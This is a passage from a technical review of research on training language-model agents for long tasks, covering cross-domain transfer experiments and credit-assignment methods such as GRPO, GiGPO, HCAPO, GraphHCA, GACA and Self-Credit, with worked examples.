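People who agree with Ngo about this still disagree about what carries over. Some share the laboratories' hope that training across many varied environments will build a single general ability to stay on course through a long task in any field. Others accept that humans have such an ability but doubt that current training produces it in models. They think models learn to handle tasks up to a certain length and then need much more training to go further, instead of learning a procedure they could continue indefinitely. Men and colleagues' small recipe models behaved this way.

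Another view is that people have no special skill at long tasks. Those who run research projects well have usually run several of similar length before, and students who have only written three-paragraph essays struggle with their first long paper. On this view, people seem to have a general ability because they need so few examples to learn each kind of task. A developer who accepts this view would have an agent run simulated businesses for several complete years and try to make it learn more from each year. A developer who believes in a single general ability could train the agent on long software projects and expect it to get better at running a business too.

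The two beliefs lead to different predictions about an agent that has finished many long software projects but has never run a business. If there is one general planning ability, the agent should run a retail business noticeably better in its first year than an agent that knows as much about retail but has finished only short projects. If people succeed through similar experience and fast learning, the agent should do poorly in its first year, though a fast learner should do much better by its third.

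It would also matter how much of the shop's year is one long task rather than a series of short ones. Some long jobs are easy to hand over, because a competent newcomer could read the notes and carry on. Others depend on many particulars that only make sense together, such as why a supplier gives better terms in spring and what the landlord conceded in return for a longer lease. An agent could do the first kind of job for a year as a series of short tasks. Replacing the agent each month with a fresh copy that has only the notes would show how much of the shop's work can be done this way.

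## Does training in one domain improve long tasks in another?

Training in one domain sometimes improves performance on long tasks in another. In the most favourable experiment, a large model trained on long office tasks became better at fixing software. But a small model trained on formal puzzles could not solve any puzzles of a new kind, and a mid-sized model trained in one simulated environment usually got worse in the others. None of these experiments compares long training tasks with short ones, so even the favourable result doesn't show that practice at long tasks caused the improvement.

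### No transfer between formal puzzles

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve planning problems written in PDDL. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten domains from a planning competition, including stacking blocks and carrying cars by ferry. A conventional planner solved the problems, and the model learned to reproduce its plans. The model received the full rules of the domain with each problem, so it could in principle have planned in a domain it had never seen.

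On 1,000 new problems from the ten domains, 82.9 per cent of the model's plans were valid. On 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, it produced no valid plans, so its true success rate on such problems is probably below 0.6 per cent.

The failed plans were grammatical and rarely used an action whose conditions weren't met, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could take legal steps in a new domain but couldn't choose ones that led to an unfamiliar goal.

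The researchers tried three changes to the training. In one, they replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary code and used new codes for each problem, so that the model would have to rely on the problem's structure. In another, they shortened the notation by removing time stamps and brackets from the plans. Finally, they took a model partly trained on the shorter notation and trained it further with GRPO, using a plan checker to score its attempts. A plan scored 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if it obeyed the rules but didn't reach the goal, and −0.1 if it broke a rule.

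| Training | Ten known domains | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 82.9% | 0% |
| Names replaced by codes | 71.4% | 0% |
| Shorter notation | 72.2% | 0% |
| Shorter notation, then plan checker | 78.1% | 0% |

The plan checker looked promising because it accepts any plan that works, whereas imitation rewards the model for matching the planner's exact text. Training with the checker helped in the known domains. Success at stacking blocks was 90 per cent with the original notation and 4 per cent with the shorter notation alone, and adding the checker to the shorter notation raised success to 92 per cent. But the checker scored only plans in the ten training domains, so the training did not favour methods that would also work in a new domain.

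The study tested one small model on two domains, with one training run per version. Larger models can plan from unfamiliar rules, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Corrêa and colleagues' renamed puzzles. Training on ten domains did not give this small model that ability.

World models have a similar problem. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to turn written descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to predict the embedding of the next state. In each test, the network ranked 128 candidate states, and its prediction counted as correct if the true next state was in the top five.

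| What the network had trained on | Correct |
|---|---|
| Other steps from the same problems | 99.7% |
| Other problems in the same domain | 54.6% |
| Eight other domains | 9.2% |
| One other domain | 6.6% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 3.9% |

Transfer between two domains was best when the network was trained on problems about a ferry that carries cars and tested on problems about trucks and aeroplanes that deliver packages, where it was correct 22.3 per cent of the time. Both domains involve moving objects between places.

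The embeddings caused part of the difficulty. Most of the text describing a state stays the same after an action, so the text's embedding hardly changes. With one of the language models, listing the same facts in a different order changed the embedding more than carrying out an action did. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with counts of short letter sequences, the success rate on new problems in three known domains rose from 57 to 79 per cent.

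That comparison doesn't explain the failure in new domains, because the network had already trained on all three. Shlomi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The embeddings may group states by wording rather than by the similar roles that objects play in different domains, or the network may learn what actions do in a way too specific to one domain. Their experiments don't distinguish between these causes.

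### From office work to software

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, report the strongest evidence for transfer. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if long office tasks proved widely useful for training. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns with tools and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

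The model rarely completed enough of a task by itself to earn a reward, so it first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained with reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt was the share of the task's criteria that the final result met.

The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software repositories, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. Its scores also rose from 10 to 27.5 per cent on 40 new office tasks and from 22.2 to 31.8 per cent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many different tools. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports gains of 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2. It uses the same base model and the same 363 tasks and reports the same gain on SWE-Bench Pro, so the results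 in both papers probably come from the same trained model.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, and must therefore have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split as uneven as 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if training had made no difference. But this calculation doesn't account for how much results vary between training runs, and the researchers did only one.

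The agent's way of working on software also changed:

| SWE-Bench Pro runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that include a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs with further edits after a passed test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of retrieved information that was repeated | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 416 | 112 |

The increase in testing is the most persuasive of these changes, because an agent that tests its code can find out when a fix doesn't work. The fall in patch size is harder to interpret. A few very large patches could account for much of the original average, and a shorter patch isn't necessarily better.

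Ritchie and colleagues attribute the improvement to four behaviours. *Goal formation* means choosing the right immediate target, given the overall goal and what the agent knows so far. *State construction* means gathering and retaining the relevant information. *Goal stability* means keeping to the overall requirements while dealing with a local problem. *Verification* means getting evidence that the work has achieved its goal.

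The examples of verification come from one software task and one office task. In the software task, the agent had to rewrite a component of a chat application and replace some of its old functions. The original model checked that the new functions existed but left other parts of the program calling the old functions it had removed. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a check on the code. In the office task, the agent had to compare a library's history books with records in several files. The original model read only part of a spreadsheet, made a list of 44 books and checked that list. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing.

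These examples illustrate the explanation but are weak evidence for it. The researchers examined only the 103 tasks, across three benchmarks, that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved. The trained model is bound to look better on tasks chosen this way, and the analysis leaves out the 35 or so software tasks on which the trained model did worse. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to find where each failed attempt went wrong, reviewed its reports by hand, and developed the four categories from the same cases.

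The gain in software may also have come from Kimi K2.6. A model that has learned to check its work when programming may do so in office tasks too, and another model could pick up the habit by imitating it. Ritchie and colleagues compare only the original model with the final one, so their results don't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

Ritchie and colleagues also had no comparison group trained on software, so their results can't show whether office work is an efficient way to improve at software. They had no group trained on short office tasks either, which they would need to tell whether the length of the tasks mattered. They acknowledge both gaps and describe the link to long-horizon work as a hypothesis.

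### Losing less ability elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta and several universities (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* and found mostly losses in performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks), Sokoban, and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). They repeated each experiment three times.

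Before this training, the model had a short warm-up on examples from every environment except Sokoban. After the warm-up, it succeeded in 14 to 38 per cent of tasks, depending on the environment. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate rose or fell after reinforcement learning, with the three other environments averaged.

| Trained in | Change there | Change elsewhere | Change elsewhere with irrelevant text added |
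|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | −5.5 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | −0.3 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | −2.5 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | Not reported |

Without the added text, all twelve scores in the other environments fell. Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment without the warm-up, leaving out SciWorld, where the model almost always failed. Of the six scores in that run, four fell and two rose by at most 1.5 points. So when they find that training in one environment generalizes better than training in another, they mostly mean that the agent loses less of what it could already do. This finding is useful to a developer who wants to train an agent for one job without making it worse at others, but it is not evidence that the agent learned to plan in one domain and used that skill in another.

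Agents tended to lose less performance when their training environment had more information in each state and required more complex planning. The researchers measured information by the number of characters in a state's description and planning complexity by the average length of a run. Sokoban and SciWorld scored fairly high on both. Realism mattered less. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract grid kept more of its ability in SciWorld than one trained in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's tasks resemble SciWorld's.

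With only four environments, many other properties could have produced the same ranking. The measure of planning complexity is also crude. It counts every failed run as 50 steps, so it mixes a task's length with its difficulty. ALFWorld and SciWorld, the environments with the largest and smallest losses, have very similar values of 42.0 and 43.5 steps.

The agent trained in ALFWorld also improved most at its own tasks, so it may have lost more elsewhere only because it had changed more. To test this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points the ALFWorld agent lost.

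The amount of information is the only factor that Liu and colleagues tested by changing it. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to the state, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. This reduced the losses, as the last column of the table shows. The agent trained in WebShop even improved in ALFWorld, from 21.9 to 25.8 per cent. But irrelevant details mainly teach an agent to ignore distractions, and learning to use a lot of relevant information may have a different effect.

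The researchers did not change planning complexity, because that would have meant changing the tasks themselves. The evidence on the effect of planning complexity, the property closest to a long horizon, is therefore only a correlation across four environments.

Written reasoning also made a large difference to transfer. When the researchers turned it off, an agent trained in ALFWorld still gained 51 points there, but it succeeded in only 1 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent for the agent that reasoned in writing. An agent can evidently improve in one environment by learning habits that don't help in another.

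### Predicting other environments

Alibaba's Qwen team found clear transfer in world modelling. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the team used reinforcement learning on terminal data alone to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict what a computer terminal would print after a command. They then tested the model on three other kinds of environment. A scorer compared each prediction with the real response and marked it out of 100.

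| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering tools | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Other tools and services | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The improvement in software engineering is the least surprising, since software agents often use a terminal. Web search has much less in common with terminal work. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which leaves little time to learn many new facts. The model may instead have learned to apply what it already knew more carefully when making predictions.

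In this experiment, the model predicted one response at a time. It did not choose actions or pursue a goal, so the result shows that world modelling transferred, but not that planning did. An agent in the shop could predict a supplier's reply accurately and still order the wrong goods.

In a second experiment from the same paper, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on prediction alone, then tested it as an agent. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 42.2 to 47.4 per cent, and its score on BFCL v4, a test of tool use, rose from 62.3 to 71.3 per cent. The prediction training data included software but no function calling, which BFCL tests.

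The team also checked the predictions the model made in its written reasoning during terminal tasks. The share that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent after training. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on an email server that kept rejecting messages. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the route would not help, because the server checked the recipient first. The model then changed the list of accepted recipients, which solved the problem. The untrained model kept changing the route until it ran out of time.

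This is closer to planning, because the agent used a prediction to choose between actions. But the team compared the trained model only with itself before this training, and the same amount of some other reinforcement learning might also have improved it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the disagreement.

| Training | Model | Test in another domain | Result there |
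|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for formal puzzles | 1.7 billion parameters | Writing a complete valid plan | No success |
| Steps in formal puzzles | Small network using embeddings from a 70-billion-parameter model | Finding the next state among 128 | Slightly better than guessing |
| One simulated environment | 8 billion parameters | Completing a task | Mostly losses |
| Office tasks of 27 kinds | 122 billion parameters | Completing a software task | Gain of 5.8 points |
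| Terminal responses | 35 billion parameters | Predicting one response | Gains of 5 to 12 points |

Model size could explain the difference, since the two models that improved in other domains are much larger than the ones that didn't. But Shlomi and colleagues' network used embeddings from a 70-billion-parameter model and still failed in new domains. Larger models have usually been trained on more text too, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

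Pretraining probably matters a great deal for transfer. The model trained on office tasks could solve a fifth of the software tasks before that training, so it already knew how to program and run a test. The office tasks may have taught it to use that knowledge more reliably. Belcamino and colleagues' model had much less to build on. Before fine-tuning, it wrote valid plans too rarely for the researchers to start reinforcement learning from it. Men and colleagues' small models also needed something to build on, since a pattern learned from the alchemy teacher spread to farming only if the student's farming demonstrations already contained it.

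However, some ability in the test domain isn't enough to ensure that training elsewhere helps. Liu and colleagues' model had some success in all four environments before training, but still got worse in the ones it was no longer training on. It trained in one environment at a time, whereas the office tasks covered 27 categories and many tools. A habit that helps in only one program earns little reward across such a varied set, so training is more likely to strengthen habits that help in many programs. This could explain why the results differed, but neither study varied the number of training domains while keeping everything else the same.

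The format of the text can also block transfer. Removing brackets and time stamps was enough to ruin the small planner's block stacking, and a new domain with different names and actions was a much larger change. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tests this directly by training agents with one description of the state and testing them with another, as well as on longer workflows. It finds that transfer between two descriptions of the same state can work better in one direction than in the other. Office and software tasks cover different subjects, but the change of format between them may have been fairly small because in both the agent calls tools and reads what they return.

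Some measures can miss an improvement completely. Suppose a plan needs 20 correct steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right in a new domain from 50 to 70 per cent. The chance of a completely correct plan rises from about one in a million to one in 1,250, so an agent tested on 500 problems would most likely score zero both before and after training. Some skills, such as choosing legal actions, may therefore have transferred even though the formal planner scored 0 per cent. A much smaller improvement would show up in a prediction score that gives partial credit, or in a pass-or-fail test that the agent already passes a fifth of the time.

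A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with planning. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a 35-billion-parameter model solved 42 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro before the prediction training, while Ritchie and colleagues' much larger model from the same family started at 20.5 per cent. The two teams used different software to run their agents, and the Qwen team corrected some of the test problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the large gap suggests that many of the larger model's failures came from how Ritchie's team ran it. Practice with office tools could have prevented some of those failures without making the model a better planner.

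### The missing experiment

To test whether long-horizon planning transfers, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long tasks in the same domain, give both the same amount of training, and then compare them on long tasks in a different domain. None of the five main studies does this.

The comparison matters because training on short tasks can also help in other domains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, using the tool at most ten times per problem. On three sets of questions from science and other subjects, it averaged 53.2 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for a model of the same size that had the tool but not the training. Training on short office tasks might likewise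 have produced much of the improvement that Ritchie and colleagues found in software.

A good experiment would divide copies of one model into three groups. The first group would train on long office tasks, such as reviewing all of a company's software subscriptions and deciding which to cancel. The second would train on pieces of the same tasks, such as finding one contract or adding up the usage figures for one program. These two groups would use the same files and tools and learn from the same teacher. The third would get no further training. The researchers would then test every copy on short and long software tasks.

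"Equal training" here could mean the same number of tokens or the same number of scores. One long task of 90,000 tokens contains as much text as nine short tasks of 10,000, but it provides one score instead of nine. If the groups get equal tokens, the short group gets more feedback, and if they get equal scores, the long group gets more text and uses more computing power. The researchers should therefore run the experiment both ways.

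If the long group did better on long software tasks but no better on short ones, it would have learned something specific to long tasks that transferred to software. If the two groups did equally well on both, the benefit would more likely come from general practice with tools. Better results for the short group would suggest that frequent feedback matters more than practice at the full length.

The researchers would also need to train several copies in each group. In Ritchie and colleagues' experiment, about 112 software tasks switched between failure and success. With that many changes, chance alone would typically shift the score by about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs would add further variation, so a three-point advantage for the long group in a single run would not be convincing.

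Some recent work comes close to this design. *CrossEnv* (2026) starts from one model and compares training on tasks within a single environment with training on tasks that span several. Training across environments led to better results on three benchmarks, and the resulting agents more often reused earlier results correctly and completed the later steps. On one of the three, however, they only matched the starting model's score. The two kinds of task also differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains agents on sequences of tasks and finds some improvement in domains outside the training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of task length either.

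If the second domain were software, we would learn little from even the full experiment about how an agent would handle the shop's lease. The clearest change in Ritchie and colleagues' agent was that it tested its code more often, and an agent can't test a lease that way. The second domain would need to include early decisions that the agent can't check or reverse until much later. A simulated year of running the shop could include such decisions.

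## How can one score at the end of a long task teach the steps within it?

A final score can teach an agent about individual steps if the trainer compares several attempts at the same task. A step probably helped if it occurs mostly in successful attempts, and probably did harm if it occurs mostly in failed ones. Methods based on this idea divide up the existing score, so they don't need an outside judge to assess each step. They have raised success rates in simulated tasks of up to 50 steps, but with most of them the agent learns nothing when the attempts all succeed or all fail.

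### The same credit for every step

Suppose the shop needs 40 cartons of milk by Friday. The agent opens a list of suppliers, chooses one, opens its milk page, enters a quantity and confirms the order. One supplier, Hill, delivers on Thursdays, and another, Lake, delivers only on Mondays. The trainer runs the task four times and scores each rollout 1 if the right amount arrives in time and 0 otherwise.

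| Rollout | Supplier | Cartons | Score | GRPO credit for each of the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hill | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Hill | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Hill | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Lake | 40 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO calculates the credit, or *advantage*, of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Both are 0.5 in this example, so a success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a failure gets −1. Training makes steps with positive credit more probable and steps with negative credit less probable.

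Every step in a rollout gets the same credit. In rollout C, training therefore discourages the correct choice of Hill as strongly as the typing error that ruined the order. Across the group, training still encourages choosing Hill, because that choice gets two credits of +1 and one of −1. GRPO relies on this averaging, and longer tasks need more rollouts because the noise grows.

### Estimating the chances along the way

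An older approach gives credit for a step according to how much it changed the agent's prospects. A *value function*, V(s), is a learned estimate of the total future reward the agent can expect from situation s. The credit for a step that leads from s to s′ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for that step and γ is the discount factor. In the milk order, r is zero until the end, and γ can be 1.

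The four rollouts give rough values. Half of those that reached the supplier list succeeded, as did two of the three that reached Hill's pages. Rollout C then looks like this.

| Step in rollout C | Chance of success before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier list | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Choose Hill | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Open the milk page | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Enter 4 cartons | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
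| Confirm the order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final score minus the chance of success at the start. The value function has spread the result over the steps, and the right choice of supplier now gets positive credit.

Accurate values are hard to learn. *Temporal-difference learning* moves V(s) slightly towards r + γV(s′) after each step, using the next estimate to update the current one. This lets the agent learn before the task ends, but it creates a long chain of estimates. If the trainer updates the values in the order of the steps, the first success changes only the value just before the end. The next success also changes the value one step earlier, and so on. In the shop, a good December would take about 7,000 simulated years to affect the value at the lease decision.

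Small errors also accumulate along the chain. If each estimate is 0.0001 too high compared with the next, the total error is only 0.0005 after five steps but 0.7 after 7,000, enough to make a hopeless plan look promising.

The trainer can avoid the chain by fitting every value directly to the final score, but this brings back the noise of whole rollouts. Generalized advantage estimation, a common compromise, sums the later values of δ, weighting the one k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, the δ 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.6 per cent. Credit for the lease would then depend almost entirely on how well the value function judged the shop's prospects that week.

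For a language-model agent, the value function is usually a second large network. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains such a network alongside the policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, agents trained with PPO completed 54 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks, while those trained with GRPO completed 73 per cent. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead on both ALFWorld and WebShop, but by less than the variation between training runs. A learned value function can therefore work on tasks of this length, though it seems less reliable in a small model.

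### Comparing choices from the same situation

Feng and colleagues developed a method, GiGPO, that needs no second network. It finds situations that occur more than once in a group of rollouts and compares what happened after each action taken there. If Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t to the end, the credit for that step is

Aᵢ + ω · (Gₜ − m) / f

where m is the average of G over all visits to the same situation. The divisor f is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. The researchers set the weight ω to 1, so the comparison counts as much as the credit for the whole rollout.

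In the milk order, rollouts A, B and C all reach Hill's milk page, where their returns are 1, 1 and 0. The comparison subtracts the mean return and divides by the standard deviation, which adds +0.71 for each entry of 40 and −1.41 for the entry of 4. Opening that page gets the same three numbers, but they cancel out because all three rollouts took that action.

GiGPO still penalizes the choice of Hill in rollout C, because it scores each action by how that action's rollout ended. All four rollouts pass through the supplier list, so the comparison there adds +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values GRPO gives, and C's choice ends up with −2. GiGPO improves on GRPO in situations that only some of the rollouts reach, where it makes a fairer comparison between actions.

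It can also separate good and bad steps within one successful rollout. In an example from WebShop, the agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back to the search results and then clicks on the right one. Both clicks start from the same page, but the right one is closer to the reward, so it has a higher discounted return and gets more credit.

GiGPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6 to 90.2 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 75.2 per cent on WebShop. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training iteration. More than 65 per cent of the situations in ALFWorld recurred, partly because an unskilled agent often returns to situations it has already been in. In a year at the shop, the exact combination of date, stock and cash would hardly ever recur, and without repeated situations GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest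 matching similar situations instead, which requires someone to decide which differences to ignore.

### Looking back from the result

Another way to judge an action is to compare how likely it was beforehand with how likely it looks once the result is known. This *hindsight ratio* is

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where π is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and h is the probability of that action among successful rollouts. At the supplier list, the agent chose Hill in three rollouts out of four, but in both of the successful ones, so the ratio for Hill is 1/0.75, or 1.33. For Lake it is zero.

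Counting works in a group of four with two suppliers, but not when an action can be any piece of text. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the agent's own language model to estimate the ratio. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final situation to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action. It divides this probability by the average for all actions in the rollout, limits extreme values, and multiplies the result by the rollout's discounted final reward. The credit for each step combines this hindsight score with the usual GRPO credit.

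The average over the rollout is a questionable substitute for π(a | s). An obvious action, such as opening the supplier list, may be almost certain whether or not the model is given the result. Its true ratio is about 1, but HCAPO can give it a higher one because less predictable actions in the rollout lower the average. HCAPO also gives the good choice in rollout C no hindsight credit, because it multiplies the ratio by a final reward of zero.

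Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to solve the second problem. If an action always leads to the same next situation, and the chance of success depends only on the current situation, Bayes' rule gives

ρ = P(success | s′) / P(success | s)

For the choice of Hill, this is 0.67/0.5, or 1.33 again. The trainer therefore needs to estimate only the chance of success from each situation, which is a value function, rather than the probability of every possible action in hindsight.

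GraphHCA estimates these chances by joining all the rollouts into one graph, with a single node for each situation. It gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, then repeatedly sets the value of each remaining situation to 0.95 times the average value of the situations that followed it. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of this value, standardized across all steps from the same situation.

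Choosing Hill leads to the same node in A, B and C, so it gets the same credit of 0.58 in all three. With the GRPO credit added, C's choice is still penalized, at −0.42, but much less than under GRPO (−1) or GiGPO (−2).

Valuing each situation by its average outcome also matters. When Zhu and colleagues used the best continuation in the group instead, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent. Using the best continuation can overrate a situation that usually ends badly but has one excellent continuation.

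The assumption that each action has a fixed result doesn't hold for the shop. If a café happens to open across the road just after the agent signs the lease, the chance of a profitable year rises between the two situations. The formula would credit the signing with the café's effect.

### Using surprise to choose between two kinds of credit

Credit for the whole rollout is crude, but credit from comparing steps can be noisy if only a few rollouts pass through the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, a method that changes the balance from step to step:

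credit = (1 − λₜ) · (whole-rollout credit) + λₜ · (step credit), where λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25cₜ, 1)

Here cₜ measures how surprising the model's response was at step t. It is the average negative log-probability per token in that response, divided by the average for the rollout. Credit for an unusually uncertain step depends more on the comparison with other actions, and credit for a routine step depends more on the final result.

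If entering 4 cartons in rollout C was twice as surprising as an average step, λ is 1 and the entry gets the full step credit of −1.41. Confirming the correct order in rollout A may be routine, with c at 0.4 and λ at 0.6. Its step credit is zero because both rollouts that reached that basket succeeded, so the confirmation gets 0.4 times the whole-rollout credit of +1, or +0.4.

Surprise is an imperfect sign of importance, because an agent can be completely confident in its worst mistakes. Some evidence suggests that surprise still helps. In 32 ALFWorld tasks, when the model responded repeatedly to the same situation, two responses led to different actions 18 per cent of the time at the more surprising steps and 10 per cent at the less surprising ones. Shuffling the surprise scores within each rollout lowered success from 96.9 to 88.5 per cent.

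### Large gains on short tasks

All four methods use the same 2024 model family and the same two main benchmarks. The table gives the success rate for GRPO, then for the new method, and the gain in percentage points.

| Method | Parameters | ALFWorld | WebShop | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO (2025) | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 86.1 (+13.3) | 56.8 → 67.4 (+10.6) | 0.15% |
| | 7 billion | 77.6 → 90.2 (+12.6) | 66.1 → 75.2 (+9.1) | |
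| HCAPO (March 2026) | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 87.0 (+14.2) | 56.8 → 68.5 (+11.7) | 8.3% |
| | 7 billion | 77.6 → 91.4 (+13.8) | 66.1 → 73.8 (+7.7) | |
| GraphHCA (September 2026) | 1.5 billion | 71.1 → 95.7 (+24.6) | 64.1 → 81.3 (+17.2) | 0.06% |
| | 7 billion | 73.4 → 96.9 (+23.5) | 75.4 → 82.4 (+7.0) | |
| GACA (September 2026) | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 96.9 (+24.1) | 56.8 → 81.0 (+24.2) | 0.02% |
| | 7 billion | 77.6 → 98.2 (+20.6) | 66.1 → 83.6 (+17.5) | |

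HCAPO takes the most compute because the model has to process every rollout again with the result in its prompt. The other methods reuse numbers the trainer already has.

The gains are less certain than they look. The HCAPO and GACA comparisons take their GRPO figures from Feng and colleagues' paper. Zhu and colleagues report 75.4 per cent for GRPO with the larger model on WebShop, nine points higher than Feng and colleagues do. HCAPO's 73.8 per cent is lower than Zhu and colleagues' GRPO result.

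GACA also provides a better comparison, in which the smaller model was trained under the same conditions but with only whole-rollout credit. That version scored 85.9 per cent on ALFWorld, so adding step credit and adjusting the balance gained about 11 points, not 24. A fixed half-and-half mixture of the two kinds of credit reached 93.1 per cent, so the surprise scores added about four points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. Each version was trained only once. The researchers also chose the best of many checkpoints by its score on the evaluation tasks, which makes the final figure somewhat optimistic.

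These tasks are also short compared with the 7,000 decisions that follow the lease. ALFWorld's limit is 50 steps, and Tan and colleagues found that in WebShop, agents trained with GRPO took about 7.8 steps and those trained with HCAPO took 5.8. Success on ALFWorld is already at 97 or 98 per cent, so further gains there would be little evidence of whether any of these methods could find the one decision in January that mattered.

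### Turns that the agent cites itself

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method on somewhat longer tasks, in which an agent searches a large collection of documents to answer a difficult question. When its context fills up, the agent replaces the history with a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. It also cites turns at the end of the task. The method uses these citations to decide which turns deserve more credit.

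An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the trainer checks the citations against the other rollouts for the same question. It multiplies the whole-rollout credit of each turn by a weight:

- In a successful rollout, a cited turn gets extra weight. The weight is larger still if at least two successful rollouts cite a matching turn and no failed one does.
- If a failed rollout also cites a matching turn, the extra weight disappears.
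- In a failed rollout, a turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failures cite a matching turn and no success does.
- All other search turns keep their ordinary credit.

In the milk order, suppose A, B and C all cite the choice of Hill. Because C failed, that choice gets no extra weight and keeps its GRPO credit of +1 in A, +1 in B and −1 in C. If only A and B cite the entry of 40 on Hill's page, that step gets extra credit. The entry of 4 keeps its credit of −1 even if C cites it, because it appears in only one failed attempt. The weights are always positive, so they cannot turn the −1 for C's good choice into a reward.

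On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of such search questions, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0 per cent accuracy with Self-Credit, compared with 33.3 per cent with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.6 per cent, compared with 27.7. Part of this gain came from the summaries, which the GRPO agent didn't have. A method with summaries but equal credit for every turn reached 36.9 per cent with the larger model and 32.1 with the smaller one, so Self-Credit's gains over that method were about 10 and 8.5 points. The test has only 83 questions, so 10 points is about eight questions.

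The citations seem to carry useful information, because choosing the turns at random gave 38.6 and 32.5 per cent, close to the results with equal credit. The penalty for repeated failures mattered even more. Without it, the larger model's accuracy fell to 34.9 per cent, and the smaller model learned to keep searching instead of settling on an answer.

Calculating the weights requires no further rollouts and no other model. But agents trained with this method use more computing power than the GRPO agents, because they take 38 or 39 turns per question instead of 11 to 13. The method assumes that each turn contributes to the result independently. This assumption fits the lease poorly, because a larger shop pays off only if the agent later orders enough stock to fill it.

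### How far equal credit can go

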